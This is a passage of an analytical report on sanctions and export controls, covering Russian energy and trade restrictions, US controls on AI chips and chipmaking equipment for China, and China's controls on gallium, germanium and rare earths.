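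Moll and colleagues also argue that Germany could have stopped buying Russian gas as early as April 2022. It imported about 100 terawatt-hours from Russia between then and the end of August, and it still had about 160 in storage when the winter ended. Without the Russian gas, the stores would have been about a quarter full. This assumes that Germany would have used just as much gas and got just as much from other suppliers. An earlier ban would probably have raised prices sooner, which would have encouraged saving but also increased the economic cost.

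Russia may have gained more from threatening to cut off Germany's gas than from doing so. Fear of a cut-off may have made Germany more hesitant to impose sanctions and send weapons in the first months of the war. Once the gas had stopped, Russia had little left to threaten Germany with and had lost its best customer.

### Russian oil and the price cap

Russia could redirect its oil much more easily than its gas because most of the oil travelled by tanker. Before the war, the European Union bought about half of Russia's oil exports. It banned seaborne Russian crude from 5 December 2022 and refined products two months later. Here the coalition was refusing to buy, so the effect depended on whether Russia could find new customers.

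Russia found new buyers for its oil mainly in India and China. Russian crude made up about 2 percent of India's imports before the war and more than a third in 2023. Middle Eastern oil that might have gone to India went to Europe instead, much as rerouted oil had kept the United States supplied in 1973.

The new customers demanded a discount because they knew that Russia had few other buyers and because the voyage from the Baltic to India takes weeks longer than the trip to Rotterdam. Some also worried about future sanctions. In early 2023 Urals, Russia's main export blend, sold for about $30 a barrel less than Brent, the usual benchmark.

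The coalition could not have taken all this oil off the market without the cooperation of India and China, and it did not want to. Suppose Russia exports 8 of every 100 barrels that the world uses, and a blockade stops half of them. If σ for oil is 0.1, the price rises by a factor of 0.96^(−10), or about 1.5. Russia sells half as much at one and a half times the price, so it loses only a quarter of its revenue, while every importer pays 50 percent more. A 25 percent discount on all 8 barrels would cost Russia the same amount without raising the price for anyone else.

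From December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia capped the price of Russian crude by allowing their companies to ship and insure it for other countries only if the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less. Russia would still make money at that price, so it had a reason to keep pumping. The coalition itself bought less and less of the oil, which had many other buyers, but it could influence the price because ship insurance had few suppliers. A group of mostly Western insurers covered about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going ships.

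Insurance was easier to replace than it had seemed. Russia and its trading partners bought hundreds of old tankers and insured them elsewhere or hardly at all. This "shadow fleet" soon carried most of Russia's seaborne crude. Some traders also reported a price below the cap and made up the difference by inflating shipping charges. By the second half of 2023, the discount had shrunk and Urals was selling for more than $60 a barrel.

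It is hard to tell how much the cap itself cost Russia, because the EU's ban on crude began on the same day and would have produced a discount anyway. In September 2025 the EU and Britain lowered their cap to $47.60, while the United States kept its own at $60. The following month the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. The discount widened again as some Indian and Chinese refiners looked for other suppliers.

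### Choosing among five thousand products

The coalition had to choose which exports to withhold from Russia. By mid-October 2022, the EU or the United States had restricted 44 percent of roughly 5,000 product categories, covering about 20 percent of Russia's imports. Hausmann and colleagues looked for a rule for identifying which bans hurt Russia most.

Under this criterion, a ban harms Russia more when Russia buys a lot of the product, when the coalition supplies most of it, and when buyers can't easily switch to another country's version. The harm rises more than proportionally with the coalition's share of supply. Each country's version is a little different, so buyers who lose some suppliers turn first to the closest substitutes and have to accept worse ones as more suppliers leave.

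Suppose the EU supplies half of Russia's pumps and half of its valves, the United States supplies 30 percent of each, and the elasticity of substitution between different countries' versions of each product is 5. By the paper's approximation, an EU ban on pumps raises Russia's cost for pumps by 19 percent, and an American ban on valves raises its cost for valves by 9 percent. If both ban only pumps, the cost of pumps rises by 50 percent. If Russia spends equally on pumps and valves, the coalition withholds the same amount of goods either way, but it does much more damage when both ban the same product.

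The actual bans often missed this opportunity. Only 43 percent of the restricted categories were on both the EU and US lists. The restrictions tended to cover products that Russia bought in large amounts, but after accounting for the size of those purchases, Hausmann and colleagues found no systematic relation between the bans and their criterion. The banned products were no harder to get from other countries than the rest. Governments also favoured capital goods such as machinery, which Russia could keep using for years.

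Hausmann and colleagues then used a model of world trade to estimate the losses from the bans. Relative to the size of each economy, Russia's loss was typically about 100 times as large as that of the countries imposing the bans, and about 10 times as large as that of the Baltic states. This was mainly because the EU supplied 40 percent of Russia's imports, while Russia bought less than 2 percent of the EU's exports. The gap in dollars is much smaller, because the combined economy of the countries imposing the bans is more than twenty times as large as Russia's.

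In the published version of the paper, choosing products by the criterion and coordinating the bans would raise the cost to Russia by about 80 percent, at little or no extra cost to the coalition. The increase was about 60 percent in an earlier draft, so the exact figure is uncertain. The recommendation to coordinate is more reliable, because it follows from how the cost rises with the coalition's share and doesn't depend on the details of Russian trade.

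Like the paper's ranking of single products, both estimates ignore leaks through third countries and the aim of depriving Russia's army of parts.

### Electronics through third countries

Governments cared most about the parts in missiles, drones and other weapons. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Kyiv School of Economics, uses records of individual shipments to follow these parts to Russia. It covers the 45 customs codes that the coalition treats as its highest priority and a broader set of goods that includes vehicle parts and more kinds of electronics.

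| Period | Priority goods, imports per month | Broader set, imports per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | $2.29 billion |

Russian imports of both the priority goods and the broader set fell by almost half after the invasion. Imports of priority goods returned to their old level within six months, and in 2023 they were only 10 percent below it. Even that figure overstates the effect of the controls, because Russia stocked up heavily in the last quarter of 2021, which raised the earlier average. Without that quarter, imports of priority goods before the invasion averaged about $0.89 billion a month, slightly less than in 2023. Imports of the broader set in 2023 were still about a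 fifth below their earlier average when that quarter is excluded.

The goods now took a different route. The table shows how much of the trade in priority goods involved the coalition and mainland China at each stage in 2023.

| Stage | Coalition countries | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company behind the product | 43.9 percent | 41.0 percent |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9 percent | 63.1 percent |
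| Location of the final seller | 9.7 percent | 38.0 percent |
| Place of the last shipment to Russia | 4.8 percent | 53.2 percent |

Hong Kong accounted for another 31 percent of final sales, and Turkey and the United Arab Emirates together for about 10 percent. A typical chip might go from an American company's factory in Malaysia to a distributor in China and then to a small trader in Hong Kong. The American company may never learn that the chip went to Russia. The largest seller handled less than 2 percent of the trade, so shutting down any one trader made little difference.

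The table also shows that a single figure for the coalition share can mislead. Coalition companies were responsible for almost half of the goods, but coalition customs officers could inspect only about 5 percent of them on the way to Russia. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States forbid sales of many foreign-made chips, but it doesn't provide inspectors in Hong Kong to enforce the ban. Some of the remaining trade was also legal, because the controls had exemptions and differed between countries.

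Russia had not found good replacements for Western chips. Ukrainian officials identified about 2,800 foreign parts in captured or destroyed weapons, and 95 percent came from companies based in coalition countries. American companies alone accounted for 72 percent, and Chinese companies for 4 percent. Some of the parts may have entered Russia before the controls, and investigators can examine only the weapons they recover. But the Ukrainian government estimated that Russia's missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 at the end of 2023, which would have been difficult with old stocks of parts alone.

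Bilousova and colleagues conclude that export controls could still seriously restrict Russian arms production if governments enforced them better. Russia's continued need for the parts supports their conclusion, but many of these parts were cheap, ordinary chips that factories make by the million for cars and household appliances. This makes them even harder to track than the small computers of the 1990s. The diversion of AI chips to China later raised similar problems, though those chips are far fewer and more expensive.

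### Higher prices and a shorter list

Import figures in dollars understate how much the controls reduced the quantity of goods reaching Russia, because Russia was paying more for each item. Economists at the Bank of Finland reported in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised their prices to Russia for controlled goods by about 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 9 percent for other customers. If the same increase applied to all the priority goods, a 10 percent fall in spending would mean a fall of about half in the quantity. Prices may have risen less by 2023, though, and some of the increase may reflect better products. The higher prices left Russia less money for other things, but they didn't stop missile factories that had priority in the budget.

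The controls affected machine tools differently from chips. Russia had bought most of its advanced computer-controlled machines from Europe, Japan and Taiwan. After those suppliers withdrew, Chinese makers' share of its imports rose from about an eighth to more than half by mid-2023. Russian arms factories also kept the Western machines they already had, and a slightly less precise Chinese machine can still cut metal for artillery shells. Denying spare parts and software updates may do more harm than denying new machines, at least for the most precise work.

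Governments could not check every shipment in the thousands of categories they had restricted, so in 2023 they agreed on a common priority list and asked manufacturers, banks and customs officers to watch those goods first. The top group was four customs codes for integrated circuits. In February 2024 governments added five codes for machine tools and their parts, which brought the list to 50 codes. The full controls stayed in force, and the list mainly helped governments make better use of a limited number of investigators.

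In December 2023 the United States also threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they financed trade for Russia's military industry. Many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, and China's exports of priority goods to Russia fell in early 2024. A bank that needs dollars has much more to lose from sanctions than a Hong Kong trading company that can close and reopen under another name. But smaller banks with little business abroad were willing to take over some of the payments, usually for a higher fee.

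Russia continued to obtain foreign-made parts for its weapons. In October 2025 President Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had launched in a single night contained more than 100,000 foreign-made components. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such figures, and a count of components doesn't show how many more weapons Russia would have built without the controls. But a count this high makes it very unlikely that the controls had cut off the supply.

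## Designing the AI chip controls around concentrated suppliers

Unlike the ordinary chips in Russian missiles, a chip for training AI models costs tens of thousands of dollars, and nobody can make one without machines, software and parts that very few companies sell. The United States built its controls on China around those companies.

An AI chip has a processor, which does many multiplications at once, and fast memory mounted beside it. Engineers design the processor with specialised software and send the design to a factory. The factory builds up the circuits in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Deposition machines add a thin film, lithography machines print a pattern on it with light, and etching machines cut away the unwanted parts. A packaging plant then joins the processor to memory from another company.

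### Who supplies each stage

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured supplier concentration at most of these stages as of July 2026. The table's last column is a rough estimate of how long a well-funded newcomer would need to catch up, based mainly on how long the current suppliers took.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Leading share | HHI | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
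| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74 percent (three firms) | 2,030 | Five to ten years for a full set |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100 percent | 10,000 | More than ten years |
| All chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, ASML, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | 70 percent (five firms) | Not reported | A few years for many etching and deposition tools |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 92 percent (Taiwan) | Not reported | Five years or more, even with the right machines |
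| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57 percent (one firm) | 4,174 | About four years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90 percent | 8,100 | Two to five years |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86 percent | Not reported | Two or three years for a chip, longer for its software |

Chip design software has to place tens of billions of transistors and predict whether they will work together. A newcomer must write dozens of programs, then persuade a chip manufacturer to test them and share data about its process. Two of the three leading suppliers are American, and the third, which Siemens bought in 2017, still has its headquarters in Oregon. Chinese firms already sell some of the simpler programs. Old copies of Western software keep running, though they become less useful as manufacturing methods change.

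Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest chip patterns. In ASML's machine, a laser hits tiny drops of tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and extremely smooth mirrors made by Germany's Zeiss direct it onto the wafer. A machine can weigh 165 tons and costs more than $100 million. ASML and its partners took about twenty years to go from early research to mass production. A Chinese developer knows that the method works and can hire people who have worked on it, but can't buy the parts. By late 2025, a Chinese team had reportedly built a prototype that produced the light but had not made working chips.

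The markets for etching and deposition tools are easier to enter. A factory uses these tools for hundreds of steps, so a new supplier can begin with the least demanding ones and test its machine beside an established supplier's. The Chinese companies AMEC and Naura have grown this way, though Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron still lead. In 2015 the US Commerce Department applied its foreign availability test to one class of etching machine, found that a Chinese company could supply comparable machines in sufficient quantity, and lifted the control.

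A good chip factory needs more than the right machines. Samsung and Intel can buy the same EUV machines as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, but both have struggled to match the share of working chips TSMC gets from each wafer. This supports the view of the Bucy report's semiconductor subcommittee that manufacturing know-how mattered most in its industry. A new factory also takes about three years to build before its engineers can start learning.

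High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips joined by thousands of tiny vertical connections. SK Hynix of South Korea began mass-producing HBM3, one type of this memory, in 2022. Chinese makers planned to ship their own HBM3 in 2026, after Korean firms had moved on to newer types.

In chip design, Nvidia's lead depends heavily on software. AMD's best chip of 2025 was slightly faster than Nvidia's on one common measure, but programmers have been building on Nvidia's CUDA software since 2007, and most customers don't want to rewrite their programs. However, a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia chips has to rewrite its programs anyway, so under an embargo Nvidia's chips are probably easier to replace than its 86 percent share suggests.

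### What the index leaves out

The index depends on how the analyst defines the market. ASML scores 10,000 because the market is defined as EUV machines only. Older lithography machines can print some of the same patterns by exposing each layer several times, and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made fairly advanced processors this way, though it gets fewer working chips per wafer and each costs more to make.

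A broad boundary causes the opposite problem. If the five leading equipment makers split their 70 percent of the market equally, they would add only 5 × 14², or 980, to the index. Akimitsu notes that US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. The equipment market could therefore look fairly competitive, even though it includes a machine that only one company makes.

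The index also doesn't measure how long a supplier's position will last. Packaging scores 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000, but packaging plants print much coarser patterns, and older machines can do most of that work. Some of the underlying figures are old. Taiwan's 92 percent share comes from research published in 2021, before TSMC began making advanced processors in Arizona.

The number of governments involved in an export control may matter more than the concentration index. Three of the five leading equipment makers are American, one is Dutch and one is Japanese. The United States also has most of the design software and the leading designer of AI chips. It could start the controls alone, but it needed the Netherlands for EUV lithography, Japan for other equipment, Taiwan for manufacturing and South Korea for memory.

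### From Huawei to all of China

The earliest of these controls targeted the most concentrated part of the chip supply chain. In 2018 the United States began urging the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), China would otherwise have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more later.

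In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The listing left a large gap because TSMC could still make Huawei's processors in Taiwan. The United States closed this gap in 2020 by expanding the foreign direct product rule. By August the rule covered foreign-made chips whenever a factory used American software or equipment to make them and Huawei was involved in the sale. TSMC could not make advanced chips without American tools, so it stopped supplying Huawei, which had provided about 14 percent of its revenue the year before.

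Kevin Wolf ran US export controls under President Obama and now advises companies on them as a lawyer. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes the 2020 rule as the model for what followed. He also notes that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said it must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Sullivan's goal went further than that of the Bucy task force, which had wanted to protect lead time mainly in revolutionary advances.

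The October 2022 rule applied to China as a whole. Earlier controls had blocked sales to the Chinese military while letting civilian companies buy the same chips, and some of those companies passed them on. The new rule restricted three things at once:

- **AI chips.** Exporters needed a licence for any chip that was above limits on both its processing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips.
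- **Equipment for advanced factories.** The rule covered plants making processors at 16 nanometres or below, and the more advanced kinds of memory. A lower nanometre figure means a more advanced generation of chips.
- **Help from Americans.** US citizens and companies needed a licence to support those factories, even if the equipment involved was entirely foreign. Chipmaking machines need constant servicing, so this affected machines that China already owned.

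Wolf describes the approach as controlling "the thing to make the thing". Chips help engineers design weapons, machines make the chips, and specialised parts go into the machines, so governments can control any of the three.

The Netherlands and Japan said in March 2023 that they would also restrict chipmaking equipment. Japan's rule, which covers 23 types of equipment, took effect in July, and the Dutch rule in September. Chinese factories used the delay to stock up. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data showing that China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

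In October 2023 the United States changed the limits for chips and extended the controls to 43 more countries, mainly to stop resale to China. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies now needed a licence wherever they were. The United States also tightened its control over Chinese designs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a Chinese company that designs a restricted chip with American software needs a US licence to send the design file to a foreign factory. Factories can't easily calculate a chip's performance from such a file, so the government requires them to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and ask more questions.

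In December 2024, the United States imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and added 140 companies to the Entity List. Chinese companies could design their own AI chips and get SMIC to make some of them, but they still depended on imported memory. The new rule restricted HBM sold separately, including HBM that SK Hynix and Samsung made in South Korea. It did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell China a chip with 96 gigabytes of HBM3.

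### Why equipment controls may last longer

An AI chip fits in a suitcase and is already a finished product when a smuggler gets it into China. An EUV machine travels in many crates and needs ASML's engineers to assemble it, and ASML knows where every machine is. In the terms of the 1990s Stanford study, AI chips are harder to control than the old supercomputers but easier than personal computers, while EUV machines are about as controllable as a civilian product can be.

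The controls on AI chips and on chipmaking equipment also affect each other. If China can't buy foreign AI chips but can buy the machines to make its own, Huawei gets a protected market and the means to supply it. Without those machines, China would find the lost imports much harder to replace. AI Frontiers argues that the equipment controls held back Chinese chipmaking considerably and kept Chinese companies wanting American chips.

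Controls on equipment also have weaknesses. Like other bans on capital goods, they have little effect at first on the output of existing factories, and China had time to stockpile. They also give Chinese factories a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers they once ignored, which may shorten the time that controls on etching and deposition machines remain effective. The case that equipment controls will last is therefore strong for EUV lithography but much weaker for equipment as a whole.

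Chip controls work faster because AI companies want new chips every year or two, and older chips become less competitive even if they still run. But the government has to keep revising the limits as chips improve, and designers can tailor new chips to fall just within each revised limit.

### How the H20 fitted under the limits

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded its limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that had slower connections but kept their full processing speed for most AI work. The US government concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in 2023 it dropped the connection speed criterion from the rule.

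The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's TPP is twice its MacTOPS times its bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and the formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip that handles several lengths gets the highest score it can reach. Data sheets usually count each step as two operations already, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length.

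Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. If a company split a processor with a TPP of 16,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 4,000, but its density would still be 20.

For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the rule set two levels of control:

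- A full licence, which the government would normally refuse for China, if the TPP was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and the density was at least 5.92.
- Advance notice to the government, which could then object, if the TPP was from 2,400 up to 4,800 and the density from 1.6 up to 5.92. Notice was also necessary if the TPP was at least 1,600 and the density was from 3.2 up to 5.92.

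Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, does 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, according to the specifications in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026). Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the upper limit. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the new rule, does 296 trillion at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, both of which give a TPP of 2,368.

| | H100 | H20 | Lowest limit that applies to the H20 |
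|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes | None |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | None |

The H20's TPP was 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below the limit of 2,400. If it had reached the limit, its density of 2.9 would have been above the 1.6 that then applied, and Nvidia would have had to give notice. The density was low because Nvidia used a full-sized processor with much of it switched off. The H20 has 78 active processing blocks out of a possible 144, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, but the formula also counts the area of the idle blocks.

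Nvidia also designed chips to fall just under other limits. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the L20's density as 3.13, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2's TPP as 1,544, against 1,600. A gaming chip, the RTX 4090D, had a TPP of 4,707, just under the 4,800 limit for chips not meant for data centres. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* adds that Nvidia never fully locked the 4090D, so owners could make it run as fast as the restricted version.

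### Memory bandwidth and running a model

Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its memory. Training a model usually takes many calculations for each byte the processor reads, so processing speed limits how fast training runs. A trained model writes an answer one small piece of text, or token, at a time. The processor has to read most of the model from memory for each token, so it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

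*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates when memory speed, rather than computing speed, limits each chip. The H20 can do 296 trillion operations and read 4 trillion bytes a second, or 74 operations per byte. The H100 can do about 590 operations per byte. If a task needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory speed limits both chips, and the H20 is faster because it has faster memory.

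A 40-gigabyte model that uses 8-bit numbers needs two operations per user for each byte the chip reads. With 20 users at once, that is 40 operations per byte. The H20 can read the whole model 100 times a second, so it produces 2,000 tokens a second in total, compared with about 1,675 for the H100. With 200 users, each byte needs 400 operations, more than the H20 can perform at that reading speed. It produces about 3,700 tokens a second, while the H100 produces about 16,750.

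This example leaves out the record of each user's conversation, which the processor also has to read. That extra reading favours the H20. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated before the H20's release that it would run language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100. The example shows why that figure can't hold for every workload. The H20 is also slow at processing long prompts, because the processor can work on all the words of a prompt together and so has many calculations to do for each byte it reads.

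How well one AI chip replaces another depends on the job. A company that runs models for small groups of users could replace H100s with H20s almost one for one. To match one H100's peak speed for training, it would need 6.7 H20s. Together, those H20s would use nearly four times as much electricity as the H100 and hold eight times as much memory, and the company would still have to divide the work among them efficiently. A single elasticity of substitution for "AI chips" would hide this difference.

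The H20 also shows that supplier concentration doesn't prevent substitution when the dominant supplier makes the substitute, as Nvidia did because it wanted the sales. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from IFP, another Washington think tank, points out that Nvidia's older and newer chips compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity. When these are scarce, selling a weaker chip to China can also mean making fewer of the best ones for other customers.

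A limit on memory bandwidth would have covered the H20. It would also have restricted more products, and Nvidia could have looked for another feature to keep. But each additional feature a regulator restricts makes the remaining legal chip less useful. The 2022 rule left Chinese buyers with a chip good for both training and running models, and the 2023 rule left them with one good mainly for running them.

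### What the allies control and what they lose

The allies' companies had a lot to lose. China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 and about two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up. SK Hynix and Samsung sell memory to China and run large factories there that need American equipment. China had also warned of retaliation. Its ambassador to the Netherlands said in March 2022 that China "won't just swallow this", and China later restricted its own mineral exports.

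Many people in allied countries also doubted the purpose of the controls. Wolf, who often speaks at conferences abroad, found that most attendees accepted controls only on goods directly linked to weapons. Some told him, "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Many suspected the United States of trying to help its own companies, while others quietly welcomed American restrictions that gave their own firms an advantage. Wolf replies that Chinese advances in computing would threaten allied forces as well as American ones. His clients include American companies that would gain from stricter allied rules, but the rules support his complaint that the burden was uneven.

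The Netherlands and Japan required licences to export certain chipmaking machines. But as of 2024, no ally had copied the American ban on helping advanced Chinese factories, or put Chinese chip companies on a public list like the Entity List. A Japanese engineer could therefore service a machine in China when an American could not. Wolf's impression, for which he offered no data, was that the controls the allies shared would delay Chinese chipmaking considerably, while those that only the United States applied would quickly become less effective.

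The difference is partly legal, because most allies built their systems on the Wassenaar Arrangement, where adding an item needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years. But willingness to act mattered at least as much as legal authority, since CSIS shows that the allies had more power to act alone than the Wassenaar rules suggest. The Dutch government relied on a clause in EU law that lets member states restrict unlisted goods for public security, and Japan used a trade law from 1949.

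The United States can try to compel the rest through the foreign direct product rule. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and it counted any chip made with American equipment as American. CSIS points out that this includes practically every chip in the world. A Korean machine with one ordinary controller chip could therefore need American permission to be exported to China. The rule exempted the Netherlands and Japan, and South Korea could hope for the same treatment if it adopted similar controls.

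Wolf had argued a few months earlier that such rules work only for a while, because foreign manufacturers can remove American content from their products. The 2024 definition makes that much harder, since a toolmaker would have to find chips from a factory without American machines. But a foreign government could still order its companies to defy the rules, as European governments did in 1982 when they ordered theirs to deliver pipeline equipment against Washington's wishes, and American law couldn't stop it. ASML would then be in a difficult position, because it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

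## China's controls on minerals and the halt in Nexperia's chips

While the United States was restricting machines and parts for advanced chips, China began to restrict some of the raw materials. In July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals the electronics industry uses in small amounts, would need licences. Wübbeke and Catarata count 240 raw material items on China's control list by May 2025, up from none at the start of 2023, in *Chokepoint Politics*, a report from the consultancy Sinolytics.

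### Why a cheap metal can be hard to replace

American companies reported using about 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2024, and refined imports cost an average of $500 a kilogram, according to provisional figures from the US Geological Survey (2025). At that price, the whole amount would have cost about $9.5 million. The world market is larger, but still small enough that one new plant could push the price down far enough to ruin its owner.

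Gallium is also a trace by-product of aluminium ore rather than the product of its own mines, and much of the world's germanium comes from zinc ore. If the price of gallium triples, an aluminium company won't process more ore to get it. The company could install equipment to recover the gallium it now throws away, but the extra income would hardly matter to a company that size.

Buyers don't respond much to the price either. Akimitsu points out that a more expensive input raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Suppose a $100 chip contains gallium worth 10 cents. If gallium becomes twelve times as expensive, the chip costs $101.10, and the chipmaker keeps making it. But the chipmaker can't make the chip without gallium. The danger to the buyer is therefore running out, which a price index doesn't measure.

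Processing usually adds to the problem. Akimitsu's figures show that for several minerals the refining is more concentrated than the mining.

| Mineral | HHI of mining countries | HHI of refining countries | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,206 | 2,584 | Not reported |
| Cobalt | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79 percent |
| Rare earths | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90 percent |
| Graphite | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93 percent |

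For raw gallium the index is 9,804, because China makes 99 percent of it. Geology explains little of this concentration, since other countries have aluminium ore and could build the plants. The practical issue is how long building them would take.

### Gallium and germanium, 2023 to 2025

In December 2024 China went beyond licensing and banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025. The Geological Survey had forecast that a complete Chinese ban on both metals would cut American GDP by $3.4 billion and could raise gallium prices by more than 150 percent, according to *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole*. That loss would be about 0.01 percent of American GDP.

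*Sand Slipping Through Fingers* (2026), a study by the Indian think tank Takshashila, finds that retail prices for high-purity metal outside China rose by more than 200 percent, but that American industry used as much of both metals as before. It concludes that China failed to gain lasting leverage.

American buyers had started to shift away from Chinese suppliers before the controls. China's share of US gallium metal imports fell from over half in 2019 to less than a fifth, while Japan, Germany and Canada sold more. Most gallium enters the United States in gallium arsenide wafers, and China's share of those imports averaged about 5 percent before July 2023. In 2025 the United States bought nearly four times as much gallium metal by value as in 2024, and US factories made more wafers.

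Takshashila also lists substitute materials, such as indium phosphide in some lasers and silicon amplifiers in 3G phones. The change in 3G phones is very unlikely to have been a response to the 2023 control, since those phones are much older. There is no easy substitute for the material in military radar circuits, which were presumably China's main concern.

The official figures give some support to the claim about gallium. USGS reports consumption of 19,700 kilograms in 2022, 19,200 in 2023 and 19,000 in 2024. Companies held about seven weeks' supply throughout, so they were not drawing down their stocks. But the weight of imported gallium arsenide wafers fell by about three-quarters, from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to 110,000 in 2025. Gallium should make up roughly half of that weight, so even the 2025 wafers would contain nearly three times as much gallium as American companies reported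 using in 2024. The two sets of figures can't be measuring the same thing, and the consumption survey may miss much of the industry.

Takshashila's account of a substantial and continuing rise in import prices is harder to defend. The average price of low-purity gallium imports fell from $394 a kilogram in 2022 to $220 in 2024, and that of refined gallium fell from $560 to $500. Any large rise in the average price American importers paid came only after the ban.

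The Geological Survey publishes no consumption figures for germanium. Imports of the metal rose from about 13,500 kilograms a year in 2021 and 2022 to more than 20,000 in each of the next two years, then fell by two-thirds in 2025. Imports of germanium dioxide, mostly from Belgium and Canada, recovered in 2025. Companies may have stockpiled metal and then used it, as Takshashila suggests, and recycled lenses and scrap would have added to the supply. But a shortage of metal would produce the same figures for 2025. The claim that consumption held up is a reasonable guess, but the data don't establish it.

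The gallium ban probably did little because it applied only to the United States. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) lists only Japan and Russia as remaining producers of raw gallium outside China, so much of the metal refined in Germany and Canada must have come from Chinese gallium or scrap. Wübbeke and Catarata found that direct Chinese shipments to the United States stopped in August 2023 and never resumed, while large amounts arrived from Belgium, possibly originating in China. Takshashila's evidence therefore can't show what would happen if China cut its exports to everyone.

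### The rare earth controls of 2025

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China required licences for exports of seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule applied to every destination. It also covered magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, two elements that keep a magnet strong when a motor gets hot.

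Exports stopped at once, because each shipment now needed a licence naming the final user. Wübbeke and Catarata estimate that the two licensing offices at China's commerce ministry had about five people each. By June, the offices reportedly faced tens of thousands of applications. Officials rarely refused an application outright, but leaving it undecided also blocked the export and avoided a diplomatic quarrel. Even magnets without dysprosium or terbium were delayed while inspectors checked their contents.

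Carmakers and their suppliers had at most a few months' supply of magnets. Ford closed its Explorer plant for a week in May, Suzuki stopped making a version of the Swift, and some European parts makers shut down production lines. Some European companies had to give Chinese officials confidential motor designs to get a licence, so the controls also had what Farrell and Newman called a panopticon effect.

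An overloaded office explains only part of the delay. After Trump and Xi Jinping spoke in June, suppliers to Ford, General Motors and Stellantis quickly got six-month licences. The controls were also better suited to pressuring an economy than to weakening a military, because American defence companies account for less than 0.1 percent of rare earth consumption and smugglers could carry much of that.

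The two governments then used export controls to bargain with each other. In May the United States restricted sales of chip design software and aircraft engines to China, and it dropped those restrictions after the rare earth talks. In late September it introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Ten days later China announced licence requirements for five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium). It also announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule, which would require licences for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value.

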